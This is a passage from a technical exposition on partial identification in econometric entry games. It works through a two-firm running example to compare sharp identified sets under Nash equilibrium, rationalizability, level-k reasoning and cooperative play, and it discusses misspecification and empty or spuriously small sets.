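If many markets are like this one and each can settle on any of the three equilibria, the overall frequencies are a weighted average of the three rows. The possible averages form a triangle with the rows as its corners. At every point in the triangle, the share of empty markets equals the share of markets with both firms, and neither share exceeds one quarter.

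Checking groups of outcomes doesn't reveal this. Suppose a quarter of these markets are empty and Firm 1 is alone in the rest. For every group of outcomes, some equilibrium makes the group at least as likely as its frequency in the data. The mixed equilibrium, for instance, leaves at least a quarter of markets empty. But no weighted average of the rows gives these frequencies, because any row with empty markets also has joint entry, which never occurs here.

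*Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions* (Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari, 2011) gives a method that catches such cases. For each draw of the monopoly profits, the method lists the outcome distributions that the solution concept allows. The candidate payoffs fit the data if picking one distribution from each list and averaging across draws can reproduce the observed frequencies. To check this, the analyst gives each outcome a score, which can be negative, and compares the average score in the data with the highest average the model allows. If the data average is higher for any choice of scores, the candidate payoffs are wrong. In the example, scoring an empty market +1 and joint entry −1 is enough to reject the candidate payoffs, because every equilibrium has an average score of 0 and the data have an average of 1/4. Searching over all possible scores is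 a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably. Using only scores of 0 and 1 gives the group inequalities, which are sufficient with pure strategies.

The predictions for a single market need not form a convex set, one that contains every average of its members. For example, the three equilibria above are separate points. Averaging over markets fills in the space between them, because the selection rule is unrestricted and the shocks vary continuously. The method therefore works for any solution concept that gives a set of outcome distributions for each market. Beresteanu and colleagues apply it to level-1 rationality and to correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on a common signal. If the analyst restricts the selection rule, the averages may no longer form a convex set and the check can fail. Galichon and Henry also treat mixed strategies. They use a finite list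 of inequalities for games they call Shapley regular and an optimisation problem for other games.

In the running data, allowing for the mixed equilibrium leaves the curve from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.68, 0.30) unchanged. In the mixed equilibrium of a contested market, Firm 1 enters with probability m₂/c₂ and Firm 2 with probability m₁/c₁, because each firm's probability must leave the other indifferent between entering and staying out. The chance that neither enters is (1 − m₁/c₁)(1 − m₂/c₂), which is positive everywhere inside the contested region. But markets where both monopoly profits are negative already account for the entire observed share of empty markets, 0.250. Any mixing would push the share above that, so the contested markets never use the mixed equilibrium.

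This conclusion relies on unlimited data and on knowing that monopoly profits average zero. If firms played the mixed equilibrium in every contested market, the share of empty markets would rise only to 0.260. In a sample of 2,742 markets, the size of the airline study, the standard error of that share is 0.008, so the data could not reliably distinguish no mixing from mixing in every contested market. If the analyst also had to estimate average monopoly profit, mixing would be even harder to detect, because a higher average would reduce the share of empty markets and could offset the increase from mixing.

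### Computing the set and allowing for sampling error

Simulating the model at many candidate payoffs, as the airline study does, becomes slow with nine or eighteen parameters because there are so many candidates.

Koh's shortcut needs no simulation because it uses only the probability that a single outcome is a pure equilibrium, meaning that each firm's action is its best response to the others' actions. If the firms' shocks are independent, this probability is a product with one factor per firm, and each factor is an ordinary choice probability for that firm, taking the others' actions as given. The formula 0.5 × (1 − q₂) for Firm 1 alone in the running example is such a product. With shocks from the logit family, the standard choice in studies of individual consumers, every factor has an explicit formula. If the firms also share a common shock, the analyst computes the product at each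 value of that shock and averages the results.

The logarithm of the product is also a concave function of the payoffs, so once the size of the common shock is fixed, the payoffs that satisfy the inequalities form a convex set. A computer can then find the end points of that set directly. In Koh's second application, McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's each open no outlet, one, or at least two in a market. His program found ranges for 18 parameters in 79 minutes. The method does not cover mixed strategies.

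Koh's comparison for Walmart and Kmart shows how much the omitted inequalities can matter. In standard deviations of unobserved profit, the quick method gives a 99% confidence range of 0 to 0.95 for the competition effect. Zero is the smallest value Koh allowed, so this range doesn't rule out the possibility that the two chains had no effect on each other. The fuller set of inequalities gives a range of 0.10 to 0.86, which excludes zero, though the exact range may be wider because his search tried only some of the possible payoffs. Conventional models that force a unique prediction gave 0.38 when they counted entrants and 0.11 or 0.12 when they imposed an order of entry. Their standard errors were 0.04 or 0.05, so these estimates look far more certain than the ranges, but they contradict each other.

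These ranges include an allowance for sampling error. Researchers usually build a confidence set by testing each candidate and keeping those that the test does not reject. Koh's version replaces each observed frequency with a lower confidence limit, chosen so that all the limits hold at once with the stated probability, and then solves the same inequalities. In a sample of 2,742 markets from the running example, as large as the airline study's, simple 95% limits lower the joint entry rate from 0.095 to 0.083 and the share of markets with Firm 1 alone from 0.309 to 0.290. The range for c₁ then grows from 0.50–0.68 to 0.39–0.85, and the range for c₂ from 0.30–0.50 to 0.20–0.71, so both more than double in width.

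Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026), in *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference*, check whether candidate payoffs belong to the set by imagining two opponents. The first gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1, trying to make the average score higher under the observed frequencies than under the model's. The second picks a selection rule, and any other hidden feature the assumptions leave open, to make this gap as small as possible. The remaining gap is zero when the candidate payoffs can reproduce the data, at least to any desired accuracy. At (0.50, 0.30) in the running example, the best scoring gives 1 to the two single-firm outcomes and 0 to the others. These two outcomes have a combined observed frequency of 0.655, but the model can produce at most 0.632, so the gap is 0.023.

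The contest reduces to a linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints. Profits take infinitely many values, so the program uses finitely many and computes limits on the error this causes. The candidate belongs to the set if the upper limit on the gap is zero, and doesn't if the lower limit is positive. The confidence sets come from repeatedly resampling the data and solving the same programs.

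For the entry game, this method gives the same set that Beresteanu and colleagues characterise. Its advantage is that the analyst can add some restrictions on selection directly. For example, an analyst who was sure that Firm 2 gets at least half of the contested markets, whatever the profits, would keep only the part of the curve from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.39).

### Empty sets

Sometimes no payoffs fit the data. Suppose a clerical error records one market in a hundred as having both firms when it has neither. The share of empty markets falls from 0.250 to 0.240, and joint entry rises from 0.095 to 0.105. No competition effects can produce an empty-market share of 0.240, so the sharp set is empty.

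An empty set means that the assumptions cannot all be true, but it doesn't show which one is false. In this example, the firms did play a pure Nash equilibrium and the records were wrong. Shocks correlated across firms, or an average monopoly profit slightly above zero, could have produced the same share of empty markets. In all of these cases, an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the firms were not playing Nash.

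The analyst might also miss the gap of 0.010. In a sample of 2,742 markets, it is only slightly larger than the standard error, and a conventional 5% test would detect it in fewer than a quarter of samples. Andrews and Kwon, in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, show that such tests have low power against a range of wrong models, so passing one is weak evidence that a model is right. They develop diagnostics that avoid this weakness.

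An outer region makes the problem harder to see, as Beresteanu and colleagues warn. The upper-limits shortcut requires only that the share of empty markets not exceed 0.250, so a share of 0.240 passes and the shortcut returns a set, with c₁ between 0.50 and 0.60 and c₂ between 0.30 and 0.41. With correct records, the ranges were 0.50–0.68 and 0.30–0.50. The error made both ranges about half as wide, so the answer looks more precise, but the range for c₂ no longer contains the true value of 0.5.

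Kédagni, Li and Mourifié (2020), in *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models*, show that combining a model's restrictions can hide the fact that the model is wrong. Suppose data from one type of market imply that a parameter lies between 0.6 and 1, and data from a second type imply that it lies between 0 and 0.4. No value satisfies both. But many applied studies use weighted averages of the limits across market types, because these are easier to handle than separate limits for each type. If a researcher uses two averages, with weights of 5/6 and 1/6 on the first type, the limits become 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, and only 0.5 satisfies both. Another researcher who uses weights of 11/12 and 1/4 gets limits of 0.55 to 0.95 and 0.15 to 0.55, and reports 0.55. By choosing the weights, a researcher can get any single value between 0.4 and 0.6, with no sign in the results that the model has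 failed.

The problem goes beyond averages. Kédagni and colleagues prove that whenever a model of this kind fails, there are two non-empty outer regions that contradict each other, and their result covers the group inequalities used for games. They recommend finding every way to make the restrictions consistent by dropping as few as needed, then reporting all the values allowed by at least one of the resulting sets of restrictions. In the example, that means reporting both 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1, which discloses the conflict but is not very informative.

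### Small sets

A sharp set can also be small because the model is misspecified. Ponomareva and Tamer (2011) studied this problem in a linear regression whose outcome is known only to lie in an interval. The fitted line must stay within a band, and if the true relationship is curved, few lines may fit, or none, even when the band is wide.

The depot in the running example, which reduced the curve to the single point (0.50, 0.50), can mislead in the same way. That result assumed that a depot doesn't affect Firm 1's payoff. Suppose instead that a nearby depot also makes Firm 2 a slightly tougher competitor, so that joint entry lowers Firm 1's payoff there by a little more than 0.5, and that the analyst doesn't know this.

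| Extra loss to Firm 1 near a depot | Joint entry near a depot | Payoffs (c₁, c₂) that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 0.02 | 0.151 | (0.56, 0.43) |
| 0.05 | 0.146 | (0.66, 0.33) |
| 0.06 | 0.144 | none |

An extra loss of 0.05, a tenth of the competition effect, leads the analyst to conclude that competition hurts Firm 1 twice as much as Firm 2, when the two effects are equal in markets without a depot and nearly equal near one. The assumptions fit the frequencies in the third row perfectly, so no test could reject them even with unlimited data. At an extra loss of 0.06 the set is empty, although joint entry has changed by less than 0.002. With 1,000 markets near depots, the standard error of the joint entry rate is 0.011, larger than the difference between the top and bottom rows.

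The analyst can drop the questionable assumption and see which payoffs still fit the data. If the depot may change the competition effect on Firm 1, almost the whole curve fits the data again in both the first and third rows, and c₂ can be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5. The precision therefore came from the exclusion restriction, and the single point is only as believable as that restriction.

Confidence sets can also be small because the model fits poorly. Andrews and Kwon show that standard confidence sets are spuriously precise when the identified set is empty. In that case, the only candidate payoffs that survive testing are those that fit closely enough for sampling error to explain the gap, and there may be few of these. The closer the test comes to rejecting the model, the smaller the confidence set becomes, and a reader may mistake its small size for a sign of informative data.

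Kaido and Molinari describe an entry game in which mislabelling any fraction of markets, however small, leaves no payoffs that fit the data. Monopoly profits are uniform between 0 and 1, and there are two types of market. In one type, the competition effects are known to be 0.5, so the probability of joint entry is exactly 0.25. In the other, the effects are larger and unknown, and with correct labels the payoffs that fit form an arc. With some labels wrong, the markets labelled as the known type include a few with less joint entry, so their average falls below the 0.25 that the known effects require.

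They solve this by looking for the payoffs that come closest to fitting the data. For each candidate, they choose the selection rule that brings the predicted frequencies as near as possible to the observed ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also underlies maximum likelihood. They then keep the candidates with the smallest divergence. This pseudo-true set is never empty, and if the model is right it equals the sharp set. They prove that in the game with wrong labels it is still an arc, which changes gradually as the errors become more common. In general, a small error in the model can still shrink the pseudo-true set to a single point.

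With the clerical error in the running data, the model fits most closely when it leaves 0.250 of markets empty and keeps the other three outcomes in their observed proportions. The pseudo-true set is a curve from (0.47, 0.45) to (0.62, 0.28), about as long as the one an error-free analysis would give. The true pair (0.50, 0.50) lies slightly off the curve because the curve contains the payoffs that best fit the flawed data.

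This method's confidence set covers each member of the pseudo-true set with at least the stated probability, whether or not the model is correct. Its critical value is the same for every candidate and comes from a standard table, so no resampling is needed. In simulations, computing the set was between 228 and 3,564 times faster than using an earlier method for data with continuous characteristics. How far the confidence set extends beyond the pseudo-true set depends only on sampling error, so this margin does not shrink as the model gets worse, although the pseudo-true set itself may.

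## What can be learned if players are only assumed to be rational?

An analyst who doubts that firms predict each other correctly can drop Nash equilibrium and keep only the assumption that firms are rational. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer worked out what this implies for three common kinds of game, starting with the two-firm entry game from the running example. The journal published their 2008 paper with seven comments and a reply, and several of the comments are as useful as the paper.

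### Why rational firms may miss an equilibrium

Suppose each of two firms would earn 0.25 if it entered alone and lose 0.25 if both entered. Firm 1 enters because it expects Firm 2 to stay out. This expectation is consistent with Firm 2 being rational, since Firm 2 may expect Firm 1 to enter, in which case its best choice is to stay out. Firm 2 reasons the same way about Firm 1 and also enters, so both lose money. Both firms' expectations were wrong, but each firm made its best choice given its beliefs, took the other to be rational, and could keep justifying its beliefs in this way indefinitely.

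Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced rationalizability in separate papers in 1984 to describe how people may play when rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This assumption does not guarantee Nash play. Aguirregabiria (2008), in *Comment*, cites Aumann and Brandenburger's sufficient conditions for Nash play, under which the players know each other's payoffs and rationality, and their beliefs about each other's actions are common knowledge. The condition on beliefs is the hardest to accept, because a chain deciding whether to open in a new town has no obvious way to learn what its competitor expects.

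Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, get closer to Nash play without assuming that players know each other to be rational. They require that a single belief about the opponent justify all of a player's plausible actions, whereas rationalizability allows a different belief for each action. They also require plausible actions to remain plausible after the implausible ones are discarded. In almost all two-player games, any rule that meets both conditions selects the actions used in some Nash equilibrium. But a contested market has three equilibria, and the conditions don't single one out. They also don't determine how often a player takes each plausible action, so if entering and staying out are plausible for both firms, all four outcomes can occur at any frequency.

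A better argument for Nash play is that firms learn from experience. Allan Collard-Wexler, commenting on Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, pointed out that a firm with a long record of its rivals' behaviour can estimate how often they enter and respond to that. If every firm does this and behaviour settles down, the result is an equilibrium. Rationalizability is therefore probably too weak an assumption for an established industry with many similar markets, and more suitable for a one-off decision in a new industry.

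### Removing strategies round by round

Level-k rationality is play that survives k rounds of removing strategies that are never a best response. In the entry game, the first round depends only on a firm's own profits. It leaves these outcomes:

| | m₂ below 0 | m₂ between 0 and c₂ | m₂ above c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **m₁ below 0** | nobody | nobody, or Firm 2 only | Firm 2 only |
| **m₁ between 0 and c₁** | nobody, or Firm 1 only | any outcome | Firm 2 only, or both |
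| **m₁ above c₁** | Firm 1 only | Firm 1 only, or both | both |

In the second round, each firm uses what the first round settled about its rival. If m₁ is below 0, Firm 1 will stay out, so a Firm 2 that can profit only as the sole entrant should enter. If m₁ is above c₁, Firm 1 will enter, so the same Firm 2 should stay out. This reasoning also applies to Firm 1, and every cell except the middle one now has a single outcome. No round removes any action in the middle cell, so level-2 rationality and rationalizability are equivalent in this game.

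When the competition effects are at their true value of 0.5, the outcome remains undetermined in 35% of markets after the first round and in only 4% after the second. Most of the gain comes from assuming that firms recognise when a rival's choice is obvious.

Laboratory researchers often use "level-k" more narrowly, for a player with one particular belief, such as that all surviving actions are equally likely. Here the term covers every belief that the earlier rounds leave possible, and the analyst assumes nothing about which one a player holds.

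### What the running data allow

Under level-1 rationality, each outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only one in its cell of the table, and at most as often as it appears in a cell at all. Writing P for the share of markets, this gives four pairs of limits:

- P(m₁ > c₁, m₂ > c₂) ≤ P(both enter) ≤ P(m₁ > 0, m₂ > 0)
- P(m₁ < 0, m₂ < 0) ≤ P(nobody enters) ≤ P(m₁ < c₁, m₂ < c₂)
- P(m₁ > c₁, m₂ < 0) ≤ P(Firm 1 only) ≤ P(m₁ > 0, m₂ < c₂)
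- P(m₁ < 0, m₂ > c₂) ≤ P(Firm 2 only) ≤ P(m₁ < c₁, m₂ > 0)

Three of these eight limits matter for the artificial data. Firm 2 is alone in 0.346 of markets, which can happen only if m₂ is above 0, as it is half the time, and m₁ is below c₁. So m₁ must be below c₁ in at least 0.691 of markets, and c₁ is therefore at least 0.50. Firm 1 is alone in 0.309 of markets, and the same calculation shows that c₂ is at least 0.30. Finally, both firms enter whenever each can make money against the other, so this can happen in at most 0.095 of markets, the observed share where both enter.

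None of these limits puts a maximum on either effect. A firm that would lose a great deal if a competitor entered will still enter if it is confident of being alone, and level-1 rationality does not restrict how confident it can be.

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer illustrated this with a simulation of the same design as the running example. Assuming level-1 rationality, they found only a minimum size for each effect. Assuming pure Nash play, they found what they describe as a fairly tight circle around the true values. With exact frequencies, the Nash set is the curve found earlier, which has the true values at one end, so the circle probably comes from numerical tolerance.

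Rationalizability falls between the two. Let q₁ and q₂ again be the probabilities that each firm's monopoly profit exceeds its competition effect. The markets with only one rationalizable outcome must not use up more than the observed share of that outcome, which requires

- q₁ × q₂ ≤ 0.095 (both enter),
- q₁ × (0.5 − q₂) ≤ 0.059 (Firm 1 only, after subtracting the 0.25 of markets where m₁ is positive and m₂ negative),
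- q₂ × (0.5 − q₁) ≤ 0.096 (Firm 2 only, after the matching subtraction).

The contested markets make up the rest, in whatever proportions match the data. For each value of c₁, the table shows the values of c₂ that fit the data.

| c₁ | Pure Nash equilibrium | Rationalizability | Level-1 rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 or more |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 to 0.57 | 0.39 or more |
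| 0.80 | none | 0.43 to 0.77 | 0.30 or more |
| 1.00 | none | 0.58 to 1.14 | 0.30 or more |
| 1.50 | none | 0.77 or more | 0.30 or more |

The second round of reasoning rules out many combinations of the two firms' competition effects, especially those in which competition hurts Firm 2 much more than Firm 1. But it doesn't limit how large both effects can be together.

The contrast is greater if the analyst knows that the two effects are equal. Assuming pure Nash play then rules out every value except the true one, 0.5. Level-1 rationality allows any value of at least 0.5, and rationalizability allows 0.5 or any value of at least about 0.87.

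The gap between 0.5 and 0.87 comes from markets where Firm 1 is sure to enter and Firm 2 can profit only alone. At an effect of 0.5, the first condition has probability 0.309 and the second 0.191. Their product is 0.059, exactly the largest share consistent with the data. A slightly larger effect brings the two probabilities closer together, which raises their product, so Firm 1 would be alone too often. At 0.87 the two probabilities have swapped, so the product is back to 0.059, and it keeps falling as the effect grows. An effect of 0.7, inside the gap, fits under level-1 rationality only if Firm 2 entered at least 5% of those markets because it failed to foresee Firm 1's entry.

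This gap would go undetected in practice. The product never exceeds 0.0625, so the gap is at most 0.0034, and it would take about 73,000 markets for a gap that size to equal two standard errors. The gap also disappears if the effects are allowed to differ, since a pair such as (0.70, 0.60) fits the data.

An effect of 0.9 for both firms looks too large for data generated with 0.5, but it can be checked directly. At 0.9, a tenth of markets are contested, and they can be divided as follows:

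| Outcome | Only rationalizable outcome | Added from contested markets | Total, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Firm 1 only | 0.308 | 0.001 | 0.309 |
| Firm 2 only | 0.308 | 0.038 | 0.346 |
| Both | 0.034 | 0.061 | 0.095 |

The model fits the data perfectly, but it implies an odd pattern of mistakes. In 61% of the contested markets, both firms enter because each wrongly expects to be alone, yet they never both stay out because each wrongly expects the other to enter. Rationalizability permits this asymmetry. An analyst who finds it implausible has to rule it out by restricting firms' beliefs in the model.

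### The same outcomes at different frequencies

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer note that rationality of level 2 or higher allows the same outcomes in this game as Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies. Both allow all four outcomes in the middle cell and only one everywhere else. They infer that the econometric restrictions are also the same, but this doesn't follow.

Nash equilibrium restricts both which outcomes can occur and how often they occur. In a mixed equilibrium, the firms randomise independently at rates that their payoffs determine. In any one market, the probability that both enter times the probability that neither does must therefore equal the product of the probabilities of the two single-firm outcomes. Rationalizability does not require this equality. It also allows markets where both firms always enter because each wrongly expects the other to stay out.

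The value 0.9 illustrates the difference because it requires joint entry in most contested markets and no empty ones. Mixing would leave some of these markets empty, which the earlier calculation ruled out, so the Nash set is still the curve even when mixed strategies are allowed. The rationalizable set contains that curve and extends beyond it without limit.

The paper's linear program gives each outcome in the middle cell a free weight, which is correct under rationalizability. An analyst who wants to impose Nash play has to restrict those weights, for example with the method of Beresteanu and colleagues.

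### What excluded variables recover

Suppose a market's convenience for Firm 1 raises that firm's monopoly profit at an unknown rate but doesn't affect Firm 2's payoff, and Firm 2 has a similar variable. Variables like these can determine the competition effects under Nash play. If the firms are only assumed to be rational, the variables easily determine the value of convenience, but determining the competition effects requires further conditions.

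If Firm 1 is level-1 rational, it enters whenever it would profit against a rival and never enters when it would lose money alone. Its entry rate at each level of convenience must therefore lie in a band whose width depends on the competition effect, c₁. Suppose one unit of convenience is really worth 1 and the analyst tries 1.2. The predicted profit is too high by 0.2 per unit. If the candidate competition effect is 0.5, the analyst can reject 1.2 using markets with more than 2.5 units of convenience, where the error exceeds 0.5. If the candidate effect is 2, rejection requires markets with more than 10 units. This is why Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer need convenience to have large support. They state the result for firms with private information, but the proof uses only the level-1 inequalities, which are the same when firms know each other's profits.

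We can learn little about c₁ from the same band, since a larger effect only widens it. The data give a minimum for c₁, which equals the true value only if there are some markets where Firm 1 behaves almost as if it were certain that Firm 2 will enter. The paper calls this condition pessimism. If Firm 1 is always somewhat hopeful that Firm 2 will stay out, the minimum is too low. Even with pessimism, the data give no maximum.

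Level-2 rationality removes this difficulty because, by the earlier argument, Firm 1's entry rate in markets where Firm 2 always enters then identifies c₁. But this requires Firm 1 to observe Firm 2's convenience and infer that Firm 2 will enter. If half the firms in Firm 1's position instead expect to be alone, the entry rate in these markets will be 40.4% rather than 30.9%, and an analyst who assumes level-2 rationality will estimate c₁ at 0.24, about half its true value.

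Aguirregabiria extends these results to a two-period game in which a firm pays an entry cost only if it was not already in the market. Firms have private shocks and discount future profits at an unknown rate. Level-1 rationality and an excluded variable with large support identify the effect of that variable in each period. Level-2 rationality identifies everything, including the discount rate, if the excluded variable moves profits in the same direction in both periods and the second-period entry cost is positive. Without an entry cost, being in the market today would bring no advantage tomorrow, so a firm's choice would not depend on its discount rate.

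### Games in which more rounds help

In the complete-information entry game, removing dominated strategies rules out nothing more after two rounds. If each firm knows only its own monopoly profit, further rounds keep narrowing the prediction.

In the running example with private profits and effects of 0.5, each firm enters if its monopoly profit is above a threshold that depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to enter. After one round of reasoning, the threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A level-2 firm knows this about its rival, so it puts the chance of the rival's entry between 0.31 and 0.50, and its own threshold must lie between about 0.15 and 0.25. A level-3 firm knows that its rival reasons this way, and so on.

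| Level of rationality | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.207 | 0.210 |

The thresholds converge to 0.209, the only equilibrium of this game. After four rounds, it hardly matters whether the analyst assumes Nash play. If competition reduced profits much more, with effects of 4 instead of 0.5, there would be several equilibria, and the threshold could be anywhere between 0.16 and 1.74 however many rounds the firms carried out. The two ends of this range come from equilibria in which one firm enters readily and the other rarely does. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer also note a practical advantage of this approach, since the analyst can compute these limits step by step without solving for any equilibrium.

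Molinari and Rosen (2007), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Games*, point out that rationalizability and Nash play are closely related in a large class of games, those with strategic complements (supermodular games). In these games, each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. Milgrom and Roberts proved that the highest and lowest rationalizable strategies in such a game are pure Nash equilibria, so if there is only one equilibrium, it is the only rationalizable outcome.

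The two-firm entry game belongs to this class after a change of labels. If Firm 2's action is "staying out" instead of "entering", then Firm 1's entry makes Firm 2 more willing to take its action. In a contested market the two extremes are the pure equilibria, "Firm 1 only" and "Firm 2 only", and the theorem doesn't exclude the outcomes between them, where both firms enter or neither does. The relabelling doesn't work with three or more firms that reduce one another's profits, so it wouldn't help with the airline data.

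Their main example is two firms that set prices for competing products. Suppose each sells 4 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, has a cost of 2 per unit, and can't charge more than 8. The only equilibrium price is 4. Level-1 rationality allows prices from 3 to 5, level 2 from 3.75 to 4.25, and level 3 from 3.94 to 4.06.

The range of possible costs also narrows as the assumed level of rationality rises. An analyst who sees both firms charging 4, knows demand and knows that the two costs are equal would conclude under Nash play that the cost is 2. Level-1 rationality implies only that the cost is between 0 and 4, level 2 that it is between 1.6 and 2.4, and level 3 that it is between 1.90 and 2.10. The analyst can estimate demand from sales, so only the cost estimate depends on what the analyst assumes about how the firms reason. In this game, assuming a moderate level of rationality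 is nearly as informative as assuming equilibrium, which is not true in the complete-information entry game.

Sealed-bid auctions, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid, are the least favourable case that Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer consider. At every level, rationality sets a ceiling on bids but rules out no bid below it. Suppose two bidders have private values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bidder with a value of 1 would bid 0.5 in equilibrium. Level 1 implies only that it won't bid above 1, level 2 lowers the ceiling to 0.75 and level 3 to about 0.70. Higher levels never bring the ceiling below the equilibrium bid. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer doubt that an analyst would want to give up the equilibrium assumption here.

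### Sharpness, and the search for evidence

Shakeeb Khan commented that any comparison of Nash play with level-k rationality needs sharp identified sets on both sides. Otherwise a wide set under level-k rationality may only mean that the analyst ignored some of its implications, and the comparison will exaggerate what Nash play contributes. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer had said that their level-1 inequalities were not sharp, and they agreed in their reply that the issue deserved more attention. They had chosen the inequalities because they are simple and extend to larger games.

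For the running data, the simple inequalities give the same level-1 set as applying Galichon and Henry's limits to every group of outcomes. The wide ranges in the table above therefore come from dropping the assumption of Nash play, not from using only the simple inequalities. The two sets may differ for other data.

Khan also warned about estimating how many rounds of reasoning players carry out. If no payoffs fit the data at some level, some players reason fewer rounds than that or another assumption is false. Testing successive levels until one fails can pick the wrong level even in very large samples, much as repeated testing can pick too many lags in a time-series model. A level that fits may still not describe how the players reason, since the running data fit at every level.

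Patrick Bajari thought the paper "cries out for an application". He wanted to know whether real data could ever reject rationalizability, how actual behaviour departs from Nash, and whether the difference matters for policy. He also objected that payoffs without a selection rule can't be used to simulate a policy. He was sceptical of the entry example because firms rarely enter at the same moment, entry costs are often impossible to recover, and a firm may accept early losses. He also worried that an analyst could mistake unobserved local demand, which attracts several firms at once, for an effect of one firm on another. The reply defended static models as descriptions of long-run market structure, and said the method could allow correlated shocks if the analyst knew the form of their joint distribution.

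Collard-Wexler published an application in the same issue. He counted ready-mix concrete plants in American towns at least 20 miles from any other city of 2,000 people. Concrete can't travel much more than an hour, so each town is nearly a separate market. In his model, six potential entrants have private shocks, and their profits depend on population and the number of competitors. Level-1 rationality already implied that competitors reduced profits. As he raised the level of rationality to about 30, the smallest effect per competitor that fitted the data rose from 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of the shock. Higher levels changed almost nothing.

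He found no maximum, even after 100 rounds. When each competitor does more damage, a wider range of beliefs about rivals can be rationalizable, so a wider range of entry rates fits. Assuming Nash play gave a single estimate, which he thought gave no indication of how much the data left open. He concluded that the result "casts some doubt" on published estimates of the strength of competition. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer took the same result to show how much the Nash assumption contributes when there is little variation between firms. Both readings are fair, but the exercise was deliberately simple. It treated the firms as identical apart from their private shocks, and the reported range did not account for sampling error.

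Both Bajari and Collard-Wexler pointed to a 2007 working paper by Avi Goldfarb and Botao Yang, *Are All Managers Created Equal?*, for field evidence on how firms reason. It is about how American internet providers chose between two incompatible types of 56K modem in mid-1997. The decision suits the theory unusually well because choosing the same type as a local competitor lowered profits, the choice was expensive to reverse, and nobody had experience with the technology. Goldfarb and Yang replaced the assumption of Nash play with a model in which managers differ in how many steps ahead they think. They found that managers thought only a limited number of steps ahead, and thought further ahead in places with better-educated populations.

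Goldfarb and Mo Xiao later applied a similar model in *Who Thinks About the Competition?* (2011), which studies American local telephone markets after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened them to competition. They found that more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors, and that managers' measured ability to predict rivals was higher after an industry shakeout. This fits Collard-Wexler's view that Nash play describes an industry better as it matures. However, both studies assume a specific distribution of reasoning levels and a specific belief for each level, which are much stronger assumptions than rationality alone.

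## What if players cooperate, move in turn, expect the worst or make mistakes?

Level-k rationality relaxes the assumptions about what firms believe about each other, but it still assumes that each firm maximizes its own profit, moves at the same time as its rival and makes no mistakes. Firms might instead collude, move in turn, guard against the worst case or make mistakes, and in each case the analyst needs a different rule for inferring payoffs from choices.

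Collusion, a known order of moves and worst-case thinking each predict a single outcome in almost every market, so the analyst doesn't need a selection rule. The table applies them to the running example with both competition effects at 0.5. The first row shows pure Nash play, which produced the artificial data.

| Rule of play | Contested markets | Nobody | Firm 1 only | Firm 2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
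| Pure Nash, as in the data | Firm 2 enters | 0.250 | 0.309 | 0.346 | 0.095 |
| Firms maximise joint profit | the firm with the higher monopoly profit enters | 0.250 | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.025 |
| Firm 1 decides first | Firm 1 enters | 0.250 | 0.346 | 0.309 | 0.095 |
| Firms expect the worst | nobody enters | 0.478 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.095 |

### Cooperation

Suppose the firms choose whatever maximises their combined profit and share it through payments that the analyst doesn't see. If both enter, they earn m₁ + m₂ − c₁ − c₂ in total. This is more than Firm 1 would earn alone only if m₂ exceeds c₁ + c₂, and more than Firm 2 would earn alone only if m₁ exceeds c₁ + c₂. So both enter when each monopoly profit exceeds the sum of the two competition effects. Otherwise the firm with the higher monopoly profit enters alone, if that profit is positive.

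The outcome that cooperating firms choose need not be an equilibrium. If each firm's monopoly profit is 0.8, each would earn 0.3 against the other, so under Nash play both enter and earn 0.6 in total. Cooperating firms keep one of them out, because the other then earns 0.8 alone. The highway contractors in the study by Bajari and colleagues cooperated in a weaker sense, because that model lets firms favour joint profit only when choosing among equilibria.

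The rule contains c₁ and c₂ only as a sum, so entry decisions can't identify them separately. Kashaev and Salcedo show that an analyst can still recover the sum using excluded variables with large support. As under Nash play, the analyst learns Firm 1's average monopoly profit from markets too remote for Firm 2. In markets so convenient for Firm 2 that the pair always wants it there, adding Firm 1 brings in m₁ but costs c₁ + c₂, so Firm 1 enters only if m₁ exceeds the sum. Reversing the firms' roles gives the same sum.

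With both effects at 0.5, a cartel would have Firm 1 enter 15.9% of the markets that Firm 2 always enters, compared with 30.9% if Firm 1 decided for itself. An analyst who wrongly assumed Nash play would estimate each effect at 1.0, twice its true value.

Assuming cooperation when firms play Nash makes competition look too weak. In the artificial data, which come from Nash play, the two effects sum to 1, but an analyst who assumed cooperation would infer from the joint entry rate of 0.095 that they sum to 0.5. The analyst might notice the mistake, because cooperating firms with the same distribution of monopoly profit should each be alone equally often, and the observed shares are 0.309 and 0.346. A conventional test would detect this difference about two times in three in a sample of 2,742 markets. But if the analyst lets average monopoly profit differ between the firms, the difference is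 no longer evidence against cooperation, because a slightly more profitable Firm 2 would explain it.

A weaker form of cooperation assumes only that the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Kooreman fitted models of this kind to Dutch couples' decisions about paid work, along with Nash models and models in which one spouse decides first. In the entry game, if both monopoly profits are positive, either firm entering alone is Pareto optimal, since any change would hurt the entrant. Joint entry is Pareto optimal only if both firms make money.

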